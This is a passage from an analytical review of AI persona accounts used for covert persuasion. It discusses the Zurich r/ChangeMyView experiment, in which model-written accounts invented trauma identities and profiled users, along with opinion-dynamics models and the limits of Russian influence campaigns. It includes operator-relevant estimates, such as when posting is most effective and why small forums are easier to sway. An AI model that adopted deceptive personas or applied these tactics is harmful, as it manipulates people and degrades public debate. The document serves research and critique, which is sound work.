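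Velez and colleagues' study remains the best direct test of this step, and its two hidden treatments help to explain why so much persuasion disappears outside the laboratory. The slanted view of social media had about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. The researchers paid people to discuss social media, whereas the chatbot mostly just added a remark about basic income to a conversation about something else. Hiding the aim did not prevent persuasion as long as people spent time on the subject.

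The models themselves were not the weak point. In a separate survey experiment, the two that ran the chatbot moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single open conversation. A persona account falls between the two hidden treatments, since it can raise its subject but cannot make anyone spend ten minutes on it. (Later sections examine a covert experiment on Reddit that tested models in real threads.)

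### Whether small doses add up

A single post can hardly match a ten-minute conversation, so slow steering depends on many small effects accumulating faster than they fade. Suppose that one post moves a regular reader by half a point, that the reader sees one such post a week, and that 40 per cent of any change survives a month, as in the 2025 British experiments. If the change fades at a constant rate, about 81 per cent of it survives each week, and the total approaches

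0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.6 points.

The reader would be nearly there after three months and would then move no further, however long the account kept posting.

Opinion changes probably don't fade at a constant rate, because almost nothing would then be left after ten months, and the 2026 follow-up found 14 per cent remaining. If 14 per cent of each change were permanent and the rest faded quickly enough to leave the same 40 per cent after a month, the reader would have moved by about 3.6 points after 26 weeks. The reader would then continue to move by 0.07 points a week, so running the account for longer would still add a little. The half-point figure is invented, and both calculations assume that the twentieth post on a subject works as well as the first.

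The little evidence available suggests that additional persuasive conversations with a chatbot do not change opinions further. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to mention basic income. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift more. Both averages are so small that the comparison cannot rule out that effects build up over dozens of posts. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

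The timing of the chatbot's remarks mattered more than their number. When the chatbot had a chance to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. It was 0.059 when the chance came within the previous week, and 0.034 across all participants. The researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards, and people with a recent chance may have differed from the rest, but the pattern fits with each remark's effect wearing off after a day or so. An operator might get more from posting heavily just before a vote than from a year of gentle hints, although a burst of political posts is also easier to notice.

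The weekly surveys showed no growing backlash against the chatbot's position on basic income, despite the repetition. Participants' doubts were about the chatbot itself. Forum members with similar doubts about an account could ignore or block it and would then see none of its later posts.

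## The covert experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich tested persuasion by a language model on members of r/ChangeMyView, a large debating forum on Reddit. The team ran accounts that posed as ordinary users and argued with members. Unlike the participants in Velez and colleagues' study, these people did not know that a model was writing to them or that they were in a study. The researchers have not made their names public and never published a final paper, so most of the results come from their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*

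### The forum and the delta

r/ChangeMyView had about 3.8 million members at the time. A member posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. *Winning Arguments* (2016), an earlier study of the forum, quotes its description of these posters as people who "accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view". A poster who finds a comment convincing replies with a delta (the Greek letter Δ) and explains what changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard.

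Every direct reply to a post must challenge some part of the stated view, so the forum contains a huge number of attempts at persuasion, many with a visible result. But users can award a delta without changing their minds completely. In the draft's example, a user who wants higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects gives one delta to a commenter who raised factors the user had ignored, and another to someone who argued for paying all teachers more.

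### How the accounts worked

Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023. It then assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic.** The models saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalised.** The models also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
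- **Community-aligned.** The researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The software generated 16 candidate replies to each post. In the generic and personalised conditions, these came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. A judge model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content before it appeared on the forum, so the accounts were only partly automated.

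The software profiled the person it was answering, but the draft describes no profile for the account itself, so a model could apparently invent a new identity whenever one suited the argument. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes another that claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. A researcher checked the comments but evidently did not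 consider invented trauma harmful.

### Delta rates

The percentile ranks below compare each condition with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. "Experts" are the users in this group who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval | Rank among users | Rank among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
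| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99th percentile | 98th percentile |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98th percentile | 96th percentile |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88th percentile | 75th percentile |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The gap between the personalised and generic conditions is small enough to be due to chance. This agrees with the larger laboratory studies, which found that personal data add little to persuasiveness.

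The community-aligned comments did worse, and that gap is less likely to be chance (p ≈ 0.04, if the three groups were about the same size). But the training may not be the reason, because the judge had only one model's replies to choose from in this condition and three models' replies in the other two.

The human figure is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post. Most people presumably post the first reply they write, whereas each of the experiment's comments was the best of sixteen candidates. The accounts also tended to reply early, but the researchers report that adjusting for comment time did not change the result. The percentile ranks are a tougher comparison because they compare the accounts with people who comment often.

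A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded over half of their data. They had commented on 1,061 posts when they wrote the draft, but they left out posts that were later deleted, leaving 478. If the groups were equal in size, the comments on those 478 posts earned about 70 deltas. If none of the excluded comments earned a delta, the overall rate would be 70 / 1,061, or about 6.6 per cent. That is still more than twice the human rate, but well short of the "three to six times" in the draft. The researchers do not say whether they also removed deleted posts from the human figure. If they did, the draft's ratio is the fairer comparison.

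The researchers also wrote that these rates approach thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential risks from AI. About 70 deltas awarded by people who had asked for counter-arguments are weak evidence for that claim.

By the time of the draft, the accounts had collected more than 10,000 comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. The researchers report that no user suggested that AI had written the comments. Some users may have suspected it without saying so, because the forum's rules seem to discourage such accusations in ordinary threads. When the moderators announced the experiment, they reassured members that Rule 3 would not stop them from discussing the fake accounts in the announcement thread.

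### How many accounts and comments?

Published figures differ because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 34 accounts | All those the researchers tried to run |
| 33 accounts | Those with comments in the archive released later |
| 13 accounts | Those still active after Reddit had hidden the other 21 |
| 1,783 comments | The researchers' final total (the moderators rounded it to about 1,700) |
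| 1,532 comments | Those in the released archive |
| 1,061 posts | Those the accounts had answered by the time of the draft |
| 478 observations | Those left after the exclusion of deleted posts |

Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that, by the researchers' count, Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of the 34 accounts within the first two weeks. Those accounts could still read the forum, but nobody else could see their posts, so the team's success depended on the remaining 38 per cent.

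Ho also gives the researchers' figure of 10 to 15 posts a day for the remaining 13 accounts. This must be their combined total, since 1,783 comments over four months is about 15 a day. Each account therefore posted only about once a day.

The archive is about 250 comments short of the final total of 1,783. 404 Media reported that hundreds of the comments disappeared from Reddit overnight after the exposure, which may explain the difference. It also quoted the researchers' final count of 137 deltas. That is a rate of 7.7 per cent over the full total, close to the cautious estimate above.

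### What the accounts wrote

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the archive. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify its 1,532 comments. Half of the comments were at least 226 words long. In 42.9 per cent, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history of abuse. Some 46.1 per cent referred to someone else's identity, which Jaidka and Ahmed call identity targeting. At least one of the two appeared in 67.2 per cent.

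The targeting figure probably overstates how often the accounts appealed to the poster's own identity. Jaidka and Ahmed define targeting as a reference to characteristics of the person being addressed, but their examples include "Teenagers" and "American tourists", groups that were being discussed, not addressed.

The Decoder suggests that the invented identities were part of the personalised condition. But if personalised comments made up about a third of the archive, other conditions must have used invented identities too, because they appear in 42.9 per cent of the comments. The archive does not record which condition or model produced each comment, so nobody can check this directly.

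Of the comments, 64.7 per cent appealed to first-hand experience, which a model cannot have had, 74.8 per cent cited outside sources such as laws or research, and only 3.9 per cent claimed formal credentials. By contrast, earlier studies of human counter-arguments on the forum found that most people made no claim to authority, and those who did relied more on their own experience than on outside sources.

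Jaidka and Ahmed also report that the accounts disagreed with the poster in 93.3 per cent of comments, while people agreed and disagreed about equally often. This comparison is less informative because the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the post. All of the comparisons take their human data from those earlier studies rather than from replies in the same threads, so differences in subject could account for some of the gap. Jaidka and Ahmed name a same-thread comparison as a priority for future work.

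The frequent citations fit the laboratory finding that models persuade mainly by supplying information. But Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with citations or invented identities earned more deltas, so it is unclear whether the invented identities helped.

### From deltas to changed minds

The posters in this experiment were unpaid and could have ignored the accounts, yet they awarded deltas to model-written comments more often than to comments by the great majority of frequent human commenters. This result answers a common objection to laboratory research, that models persuade only people who are paid to listen.

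However, the r/ChangeMyView posters had asked to be persuaded. Open argument worked far better than hidden persuasion in Velez and colleagues' study, and these posters are more like the people in its open conversation, because they had chosen the subject and set aside time to argue about it. Members of a gardening forum, or of a political forum where everybody already agrees, have not asked anyone to change their minds.

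A delta also does not directly measure attitude. The researchers did not ask posters to rate their opinions before and after, or contact them again a month later, when laboratory effects on political opinions have usually shrunk by more than half. Posters may give a delta out of politeness or for a minor concession, or change their minds without giving one. The data also exclude the much larger number of people who read a thread without posting. Jaidka and Ahmed note that forum members also asked how the researchers could know that all the posters were human.

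The experiment's main limitation as evidence about long-lived persona accounts is the lack of repeated contact. The archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so only 17 were further comments in a thread the accounts had already joined. The accounts wrote roughly one in 500 of the forum's posts, which averaged about 7,000 a day. Very few members could have come to recognise one of the accounts, let alone trust it. The surviving accounts did build up karma and deltas over four months, but the draft doesn't compare their early and late comments, which might have shown whether reputation made them more persuasive.

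The accounts argued against whatever each poster believed rather than pushing the forum in one direction, so an account could defend a policy one day and attack it the next. An operator with a fixed political aim could not switch sides like this for long without looking odd to anyone who read the account's history.

### Objections and aftermath

The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the researchers did not ask its moderators for permission. They wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and told members about the experiment on 26 April. They said they would have refused permission if asked, and they objected to the profiling of users and the invented traumas. They also said that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" they had originally planned to personalised ones without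 going back to the ethics committee.

The Decoder also found that the instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and that ethics and privacy were therefore no concern.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more concerned about the forum. She asked whether members would still trust that they were arguing with people, and whether the community could still serve its purpose if they did not.

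In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst describes when such research can go ahead without consent. The study must carry no more risk than daily life, it must be the only way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the intrusion. The researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably put the experiment outside the low-risk category. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils.

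The researchers' defence was that people behave differently when they know that somebody is trying to persuade them, so a study with consent could not show what a malicious operator might achieve. They pointed out that posters on this forum ask for counter-arguments, that a person had reviewed every comment, and that the ethics committee had approved their approach. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. That method avoids the deception, but it cannot show how a poster would have answered a model's comment in a live thread. (A later section describes designs that use consent.)

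According to the university, its committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four related studies and warned that this one would be "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university also told Swissinfo, in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September and started the experiment only afterwards, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. The committee still issued the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordinating with online communities before experiments begin.

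Reddit was harsher. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. He said the company had not known about the experiment until it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Its filters had nonetheless hidden most of the accounts. Reddit banned the rest and later told Research Live that it had refined its automated detection (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

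The moderators had asked the university to prevent publication, arguing that a published paper would reward the intrusion and encourage others to copy it. The committee replied that it had no power to do so, and it considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The researchers then apologised in full and decided not to publish, a decision the university said they made of their "own accord". They withdrew public access to the draft, but Retraction Watch had already saved a copy. The only public delta rates for each condition therefore come from the draft's interim analysis of 478 comments.

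## From single conversations to a whole community's opinion

The accounts on r/ChangeMyView argued with more than a thousand posters, almost always in a single comment. To change a whole community's opinion, an operator would also need to influence people the accounts never talk to. Members whom an account persuades might go on to persuade others. Several accounts might also make a view look so common that members adopt it, or stop arguing against it, without hearing a new argument. Mathematical models describe how either process could work, but there is much less evidence from real communities.

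### Models with stubborn agents

Most models of opinion treat a community as a network of people who repeatedly adjust their opinions in response to the opinions of people around them. In these models, a "stubborn agent" influences others but never changes its own opinion, which is roughly how an operator wants a persona account to behave.

The voter model is one of the simplest. Everyone holds opinion A or opinion B. At each step the model picks one person at random, and that person copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, added stubborn agents on both sides. Suppose that everyone can influence everyone else, that Z_A and Z_B are the numbers of stubborn agents, and that N_A and N_B are the numbers of persuadable people who currently hold each opinion. On average, opinion stops moving when as many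 people switch to A as switch to B:

N_B (N_A + Z_A) = N_A (N_B + Z_B).

The term N_A N_B appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves N_A / N_B = Z_A / Z_B. The long-run average share of the community that holds A is therefore

Z_A / (Z_A + Z_B).

This formula does not depend on the size of the community. Three persona accounts facing one stubborn opponent would win over an average of 75 per cent of the members, whether there were a hundred or a hundred thousand. With no stubborn opponent, a single persona account would eventually convert everyone, as *Winning Opinion in the Voter Model* (2024) explains. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves a similar result for a model in which people average their neighbours' opinions instead of copying one of them.

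The size of a community does affect how quickly its opinion shifts. In Mobilia and colleagues' equations, the gap between current opinion and its long-run average shrinks each round by a fraction equal to the stubborn agents' share of the population. In one round, each person gets an average of one chance to copy somebody. Four stubborn agents in a forum of 1,000 would need about 173 rounds to move opinion halfway to the long-run average. If members reconsidered the question once a week, that would take more than three years. In a forum of 100,000, the same four agents would need more than 300 years.

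The formula also gives only an average, and opinion can swing widely around it. With one stubborn agent on each side, every possible split of the community is equally likely. *Opinion Fluctuations and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) found in a related model that when stubborn agents disagree, the other agents never reach a consensus and their beliefs keep fluctuating. So an operator who only wanted to stop a community from agreeing would need far fewer accounts than one who wanted to win it over.

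Acemoglu and colleagues note that stubborn agents might represent leaders, political parties or media sources. On most political questions, a persona account would compete with all of these, as well as with members who made up their minds years ago. The example of three accounts against one opponent therefore strongly favours the operator. The voter model also favours the operator because it assumes that people copy a neighbour regardless of what they already think.

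### How much weight people give to others

The Friedkin–Johnsen model corrects that last assumption. An opinion is now a number, here between 0 and 1, and everyone stays partly attached to the view they started with. In the version set out in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026), person i's next opinion is

x_i(t+1) = s_i × [w_i1 x_1(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)] + (1 − s_i) × x_i(0).

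The weights w describe how person i divides attention among the participants, and they add up to 1. The number s_i is the weight person i gives to others instead of to their own starting view, so a stubborn agent has s_i = 0.

Suppose that all the real members of a forum start at 0 and share the same s. Persona accounts hold 1 and receive 5 per cent of everyone's attention, and the other 95 per cent goes to fellow members. When opinions stop changing, the members' average x must satisfy

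x = s × (0.05 + 0.95x), so x = 0.05s / (1 − 0.95s).

The members end up at about 0.05 when s = 0.5, 0.31 when s = 0.9, and 1 when s = 1. The same accounts with the same audience could therefore have almost no effect or convert the entire forum, depending on s, which nobody has measured for such a community.

In the formula, the accounts themselves move the average by 0.05s in the first round, and discussion among members then multiplies that movement by 1 / (1 − 0.95s). The multiplier is about 1.9 at s = 0.5, 6.9 at s = 0.9 and 20 at s = 1. It rises so steeply near s = 1 that a rough estimate of s would be of little use there. The final average is 0.31 at s = 0.9 and 0.83 at s = 0.99.

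The 5 per cent is also an assumption, and probably too high for a large platform. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Meta's records to examine 49 networks of deceptive accounts, some political and some run for profit. Among study participants who saw anything from these networks in the 41 days before the election, such content made up an average of 0.3 per cent of the political content they viewed on Facebook, and 3 per cent for users at the 99th percentile. The table shows the members' final average, assuming views are a fair measure of attention.

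| Share of attention | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (assumed) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 3% (99th percentile on Facebook) | 0.03 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.3% (average on Facebook) | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1 |

Even at s = 1, accounts with 0.3 per cent of attention would need about 230 rounds to move the members halfway. A regular in a forum with thirty active members could easily receive more than 5 per cent of attention, so under the model an operator has much better prospects in a small community than on a large platform.

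Stubborn members on the other side would change the last column most. If they held 0 and received 20 per cent of attention, the final average at s = 1 would fall from 1 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2. This is the voter model's formula with share of attention in place of the number of stubborn members.

According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), researchers have validated the Friedkin–Johnsen model experimentally in small and medium-sized groups. A forum full of strangers is a different setting, and s probably varies with the subject. For example, people may take a stranger's advice on which tent to buy but ignore the same person's views on abortion.

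The persuasion experiments, in which most of the change in political opinions disappeared within months, are not enough to estimate s because the fading has two possible explanations. Participants might have returned to their own starting views, as they would if s were well below 1. But the researchers persuaded them one at a time, and their friends and families heard nothing, so even someone with s = 1 would drift back under the influence of people who had never changed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to persuade most of a group at once and see whether the change still faded.

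The models also assume that the persona accounts hold their position until the community's opinion shifts. But the agents on Chirper.ai grew more like their neighbours over a year, and an account that did the same would be open to persuasion like any other member.

### Tipping points

In both models, influence grows smoothly with the number of accounts or their share of attention. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a more abrupt change. The experiment put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were paired, shown a picture of a face and asked to name it, and they earned money if their names matched. After a group had settled on one name, confederates of the researchers began to insist on a different one. The old name survived when confederates made up less than about a quarter of the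 group, but at about a quarter or more, most or all of the other members switched.

An operator would have to add 100 persona accounts to a forum with 300 active members for them to make up a quarter of the membership. Wages would once have made running that many accounts impractical, but language models could make it affordable. If opinion spreads as in a voter model without stubborn opponents, an operator with only 5 per cent of the accounts eventually wins everyone over, whereas in a community with a tipping point at a quarter, the same accounts might post for years without shifting opinion.

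The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, though, and they lost money by holding out. Disagreeing with a forum about politics carries no such penalty, and people can do it for as long as they like. The experiment is better evidence about norms, such as which words members use or which jokes they tolerate, since people follow those mainly because everyone else does.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar naming game with groups of language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. The models developed shared conventions without central direction, and a committed minority could overturn them. The size of the minority needed differed greatly between models and depended on which convention was already in place, because the groups favoured some names over others. A quarter is therefore not a universal threshold. The result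 may apply directly to forums where many participants are agents, but it is weak evidence of how people would respond.

### Making a view look common

Schroeder and colleagues describe how AI swarms could create synthetic consensus by planting the same story in separate communities and liking each other's posts, so that a view seems to have broad, independent support. An older term for creating this impression is astroturfing, which *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* describes as a strategy that can use websites, bots and invented identities.

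Agreement persuades reasonable people because independent opinions add up. Suppose that each member of a forum is right 60 per cent of the time about some yes-or-no question, and that a reader starts out undecided. One member's opinion should leave the reader 60 per cent confident. If five members reach the same answer independently, the odds in its favour are

(0.6 / 0.4)^5 ≈ 7.6 to 1,

or about 88 per cent. If one operator wrote all five posts, they are worth no more than a single opinion, and the reader should have stayed at 60 per cent. The reader has made no mistake in reasoning except to believe that the five accounts belong to five people.

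The Friedkin–Johnsen model leaves out the advantage of having several accounts. It treats one account with 5 per cent of members' attention the same as ten accounts with half a per cent each. If people are influenced by how many others hold a view as well as by what they say, the ten accounts would shift opinion more.

The classic evidence that people follow a false majority comes from Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). He asked students to judge the length of lines after a group of confederates had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. About a third of the students' answers on these trials agreed with the group. In related experiments, a single confederate who gave the right answer greatly reduced conformity. That is a serious difficulty for an operator, since a real forum will usually contain somebody who openly disagrees. Asch's students also had to answer aloud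 in front of the group, whereas a forum member can stay silent.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested a much weaker signal by randomly giving some new comments on a real news site a single positive vote. Those comments ended up with ratings about 25 per cent higher than untouched ones. A fake negative vote had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it. The researchers measured comment ratings and did not ask whether anyone's opinion of the subject had changed. But ratings often determine which comments people see first, so a few early votes could bring an account more attention even if they persuaded nobody.

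In the largest experiment on visible support, Facebook showed users a message about voting on the day of an American election. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) summarises the results, which Bond and colleagues published in 2012 from 61 million people. Messages that showed which friends had voted raised turnout more than messages that only gave information, and the effect spread to friends and to friends of friends. Social influence on a real platform can therefore change what people do offline. However, the effect spread mainly through close friendships, which an invented person does not have, and the message encouraged something that most people already approve of.

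These experiments give good evidence that apparent agreement affects public behaviour, such as answers given aloud, votes on comments and turnout. Whether it changes private political opinions is less clear. Schroeder and colleagues argue that citizens update their opinions more in response to peer norms than to evidence, but in the experiments on conversations with models, facts and evidence persuaded people most. Those experiments did not vary how many people seemed to agree, so they cannot show whether peer norms have more influence than evidence.

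Much of a false majority's effect might come from silencing people. If members who disagree believe they are alone, they may stop posting, and the balance of what real members post then shifts towards the operator's side. Newcomers would find a forum that seemed to agree with the operator, even though no member had changed their mind.

Exposing the accounts might not undo all of their effects. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* describes experiments by Thorson on "belief echoes", in which false information kept affecting people's attitudes after they accepted a correction. Her experiments tested false claims rather than false impressions of what most people think, so they are only suggestive here.

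### Simulated communities

Researchers cannot ethically fill a real forum with persona accounts as an experiment, so many simulate a forum instead. Each member is a language-model agent with a written description, and the agents read and reply to one another's posts and follow one another.

Shirani and Bayati rebuilt the Facebook voting experiment with 20,000 such agents, using demographic profiles from US census data and connections from a real Twitter network. As election day approached, the agents reported how likely they were to vote. As in the original, messages about other people's intentions worked better than plain information, and some of the effect reached agents who had received no message. The effect sizes did not match the real ones. The Facebook study is famous, and the models' training data probably included descriptions of it, so the models may partly have reproduced the published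 result.

A more basic problem is that the outcome can depend on how the researchers describe the agents. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) based agents' personas on respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, then let 500 agents interact on a platform resembling Twitter. With the full descriptions, Democrats and Republicans formed almost no connections with each other. The researchers then removed, in turn, statements about whom the agent loved or hated, which party it belonged to, and how it had voted. The agents still had their ideology and the issues they cared about, but the two sides now connected at rates close to those in two studies of real political networks on Twitter.

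The platform, news stories and rules stayed the same throughout, so a few sentences of description determined whether the community was divided or fairly integrated. Removing those sentences only from the biographies other agents could see had little effect. The agents were polarised mainly by their own instructions rather than by what they learned about each other.

No version of the personas matched all the real data. With the love and hate statements included, the agents' feelings about the parties were 15 points more polarised than in the survey. Removing the statements brought those feelings to the survey's level but left the network almost completely divided. When Democratic agents followed Republicans at a realistic rate, their feelings about the parties were milder than those of real people. A researcher who checked only one of these measures might have concluded that the simulation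 was accurate. The Twitter comparisons are also imperfect, since one covers state legislators and the other covers people who follow politicians.

Neither study sent persona accounts into the simulated community to change its opinion. The same objection would apply to a study that did. An agent told that it is a strong Democrat who hates Donald Trump will probably be hard to move, so the wording of its persona may in effect set the value of s that the simulation was meant to discover. Simulations can help researchers find out which assumptions matter, but an opinion shift in a simulated forum is not evidence that opinion would shift in a real one.

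### What happened to people who saw Russian accounts

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) campaign provides the best evidence from real communities, because Twitter identified the accounts and researchers had surveyed some of the people who came across them. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) used two surveys, in October and November 2017, of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Between the surveys, 44 people interacted with an IRA account for the first time, for example by liking a tweet or following an account. The study compared them with 1,106 people who had no contact and found no significant effect on any of six measures, which included feelings about the other party, opinions on issues and the political accounts they followed.

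With only 44 people in one group, this comparison could easily miss a real effect. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of groups this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive ten-minute conversation had an effect of 0.36, so Bail and colleagues might have missed an effect that large. Bail and colleagues also studied a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, in which 213 people had contact. This second comparison could detect effects about half as large as the first could, and they again found no effect, but the only outcome was where people placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative.

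Bail and colleagues offer a convincing reason for the lack of an effect. The people most likely to interact with IRA accounts followed mostly their own side and were very interested in politics, and such people seldom change their minds. Even for them, interactions with these accounts made up an average of 0.1 per cent of their likes, mentions and retweets.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, pointed out that these data came a year after the 2016 election and after Twitter had removed many of the accounts. For their own study, they surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users between April and November 2016 and collected the posts that could have appeared in those users' feeds. A very small share of users accounted for most of the exposure to Russian accounts, and strong Republicans had about nine times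 as much exposure as Democrats or independents.

In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about four posts a day from Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Russian accounts produced nearly 3 per cent of the posts from these three sources, but the median user's feed had no Russian posts. Most of the Russian posts arrived because ordinary people had retweeted them, which is how an operator hopes posts will spread.

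Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more exposure had changed more. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and opinions on eight issues, ideology, perceptions of how far apart the candidates were, or voting. For all but one of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The estimated change in the vote for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

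The upper end of that interval is about equal to Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. But only about 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter, so if they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a change of 0.78 points among them would shift the overall result by about 0.16 points. Twitter alone is therefore unlikely to have decided the outcome. A small effect on opinions remains possible, because Eady and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.2 standard deviations or more, and the hidden persuasion in Velez and colleagues' study had a far smaller effect.

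Both studies compare people who had contact with the accounts with people who had less or none, which is a major limitation for measuring community influence. If people who saw the posts persuaded friends who had not, both groups would move and the difference between them would understate the total effect. In the example with s = 0.9, the accounts' own first push is 0.045 and the final shift is 0.31, so a comparison that captured only the direct push would miss about 85 per cent of the effect. There is no evidence that this happened in 2016, though studies of individuals are poorly suited to detecting it. With so little direct effect, there was probably not much to pass on.

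Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, tried to avoid the problem by using a national measure, Trump's odds in the betting markets. The agency's staff tweeted about 35 per cent less on Russian public holidays, most of which have no significance in the United States. Trump's odds fell on those days, as would be expected if the tweets were helping him.

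The design is clever, but the result is fragile. The markets that Almond and colleagues used for 2016 opened in November 2014, so only about fourteen holidays fell between then and the election. On two of them, 23 February and 8 March 2016, Republicans also voted in state primaries or caucuses, which gave traders other reasons to change their bets. Prices can also move because traders read Twitter, even if no voter changes their opinion. An effect that appears and vanishes within a day would also be very different from slow persuasion.

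Another reply is that the accounts influenced people who never used Twitter. *The Twitter Exploit* (2018) found tweets from IRA accounts embedded in 116 articles across 32 of the 33 major American news outlets it examined. Both surveys would count readers who saw the tweets only there as unexposed. Still, 116 articles are a tiny part of what 33 outlets published during and after an election, and a quoted tweet may only have illustrated an opinion that many real people held.

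Eady and colleagues also warn that a foreign campaign can succeed through the reaction it provokes, for instance if people believe that elections have been manipulated and lose faith in them. An operation could do this damage without persuading anyone of its message, and could do most of it after being discovered.

These studies are strong evidence that a large number of invented accounts will not automatically shift public opinion, but weaker evidence about an account that belongs to one small community. The agency's accounts spread short posts across a platform with tens of millions of American users and mostly reached people who already agreed with them. A persona in a forum might talk to the same undecided people every week, and no one has published a comparable study of a community where that happened.

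## What AI-run persona accounts have done in practice

Nobody has published a study of a persona account that talked to the same undecided people every week, but operators have tried to use language models to run accounts roughly like that. In 2026, AI developers, social platforms and journalists exposed more than twenty influence operations that used AI in some way.

Most of the evidence comes from companies whose products the operators used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used its model, Claude, until the company stopped them between December 2025 and August 2026. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers networks that Meta removed from Facebook and Instagram, mostly in the first half of 2026. OpenAI also published several reports that year. A New York Times investigation, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway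 social apps* (2026), covers campaigns in which AI agents reportedly did everything.

No agent in these operations is known to have done everything the claim describes, which is to run an invented person's account in one community for months, earn trust there and then change people's opinions. The table lists the closest matches first.

| Operation | Accounts | Known period | What the model did | What people did | Response |
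|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Not stated | Not stated | Held conversations in his style | Set the aims, approved content | Conversations with his real contacts |
| Commercial service exposed in 2025 | Over 100 | Not stated | Wrote posts, chose when to like, share or comment | Sold the service to several clients | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing went viral |
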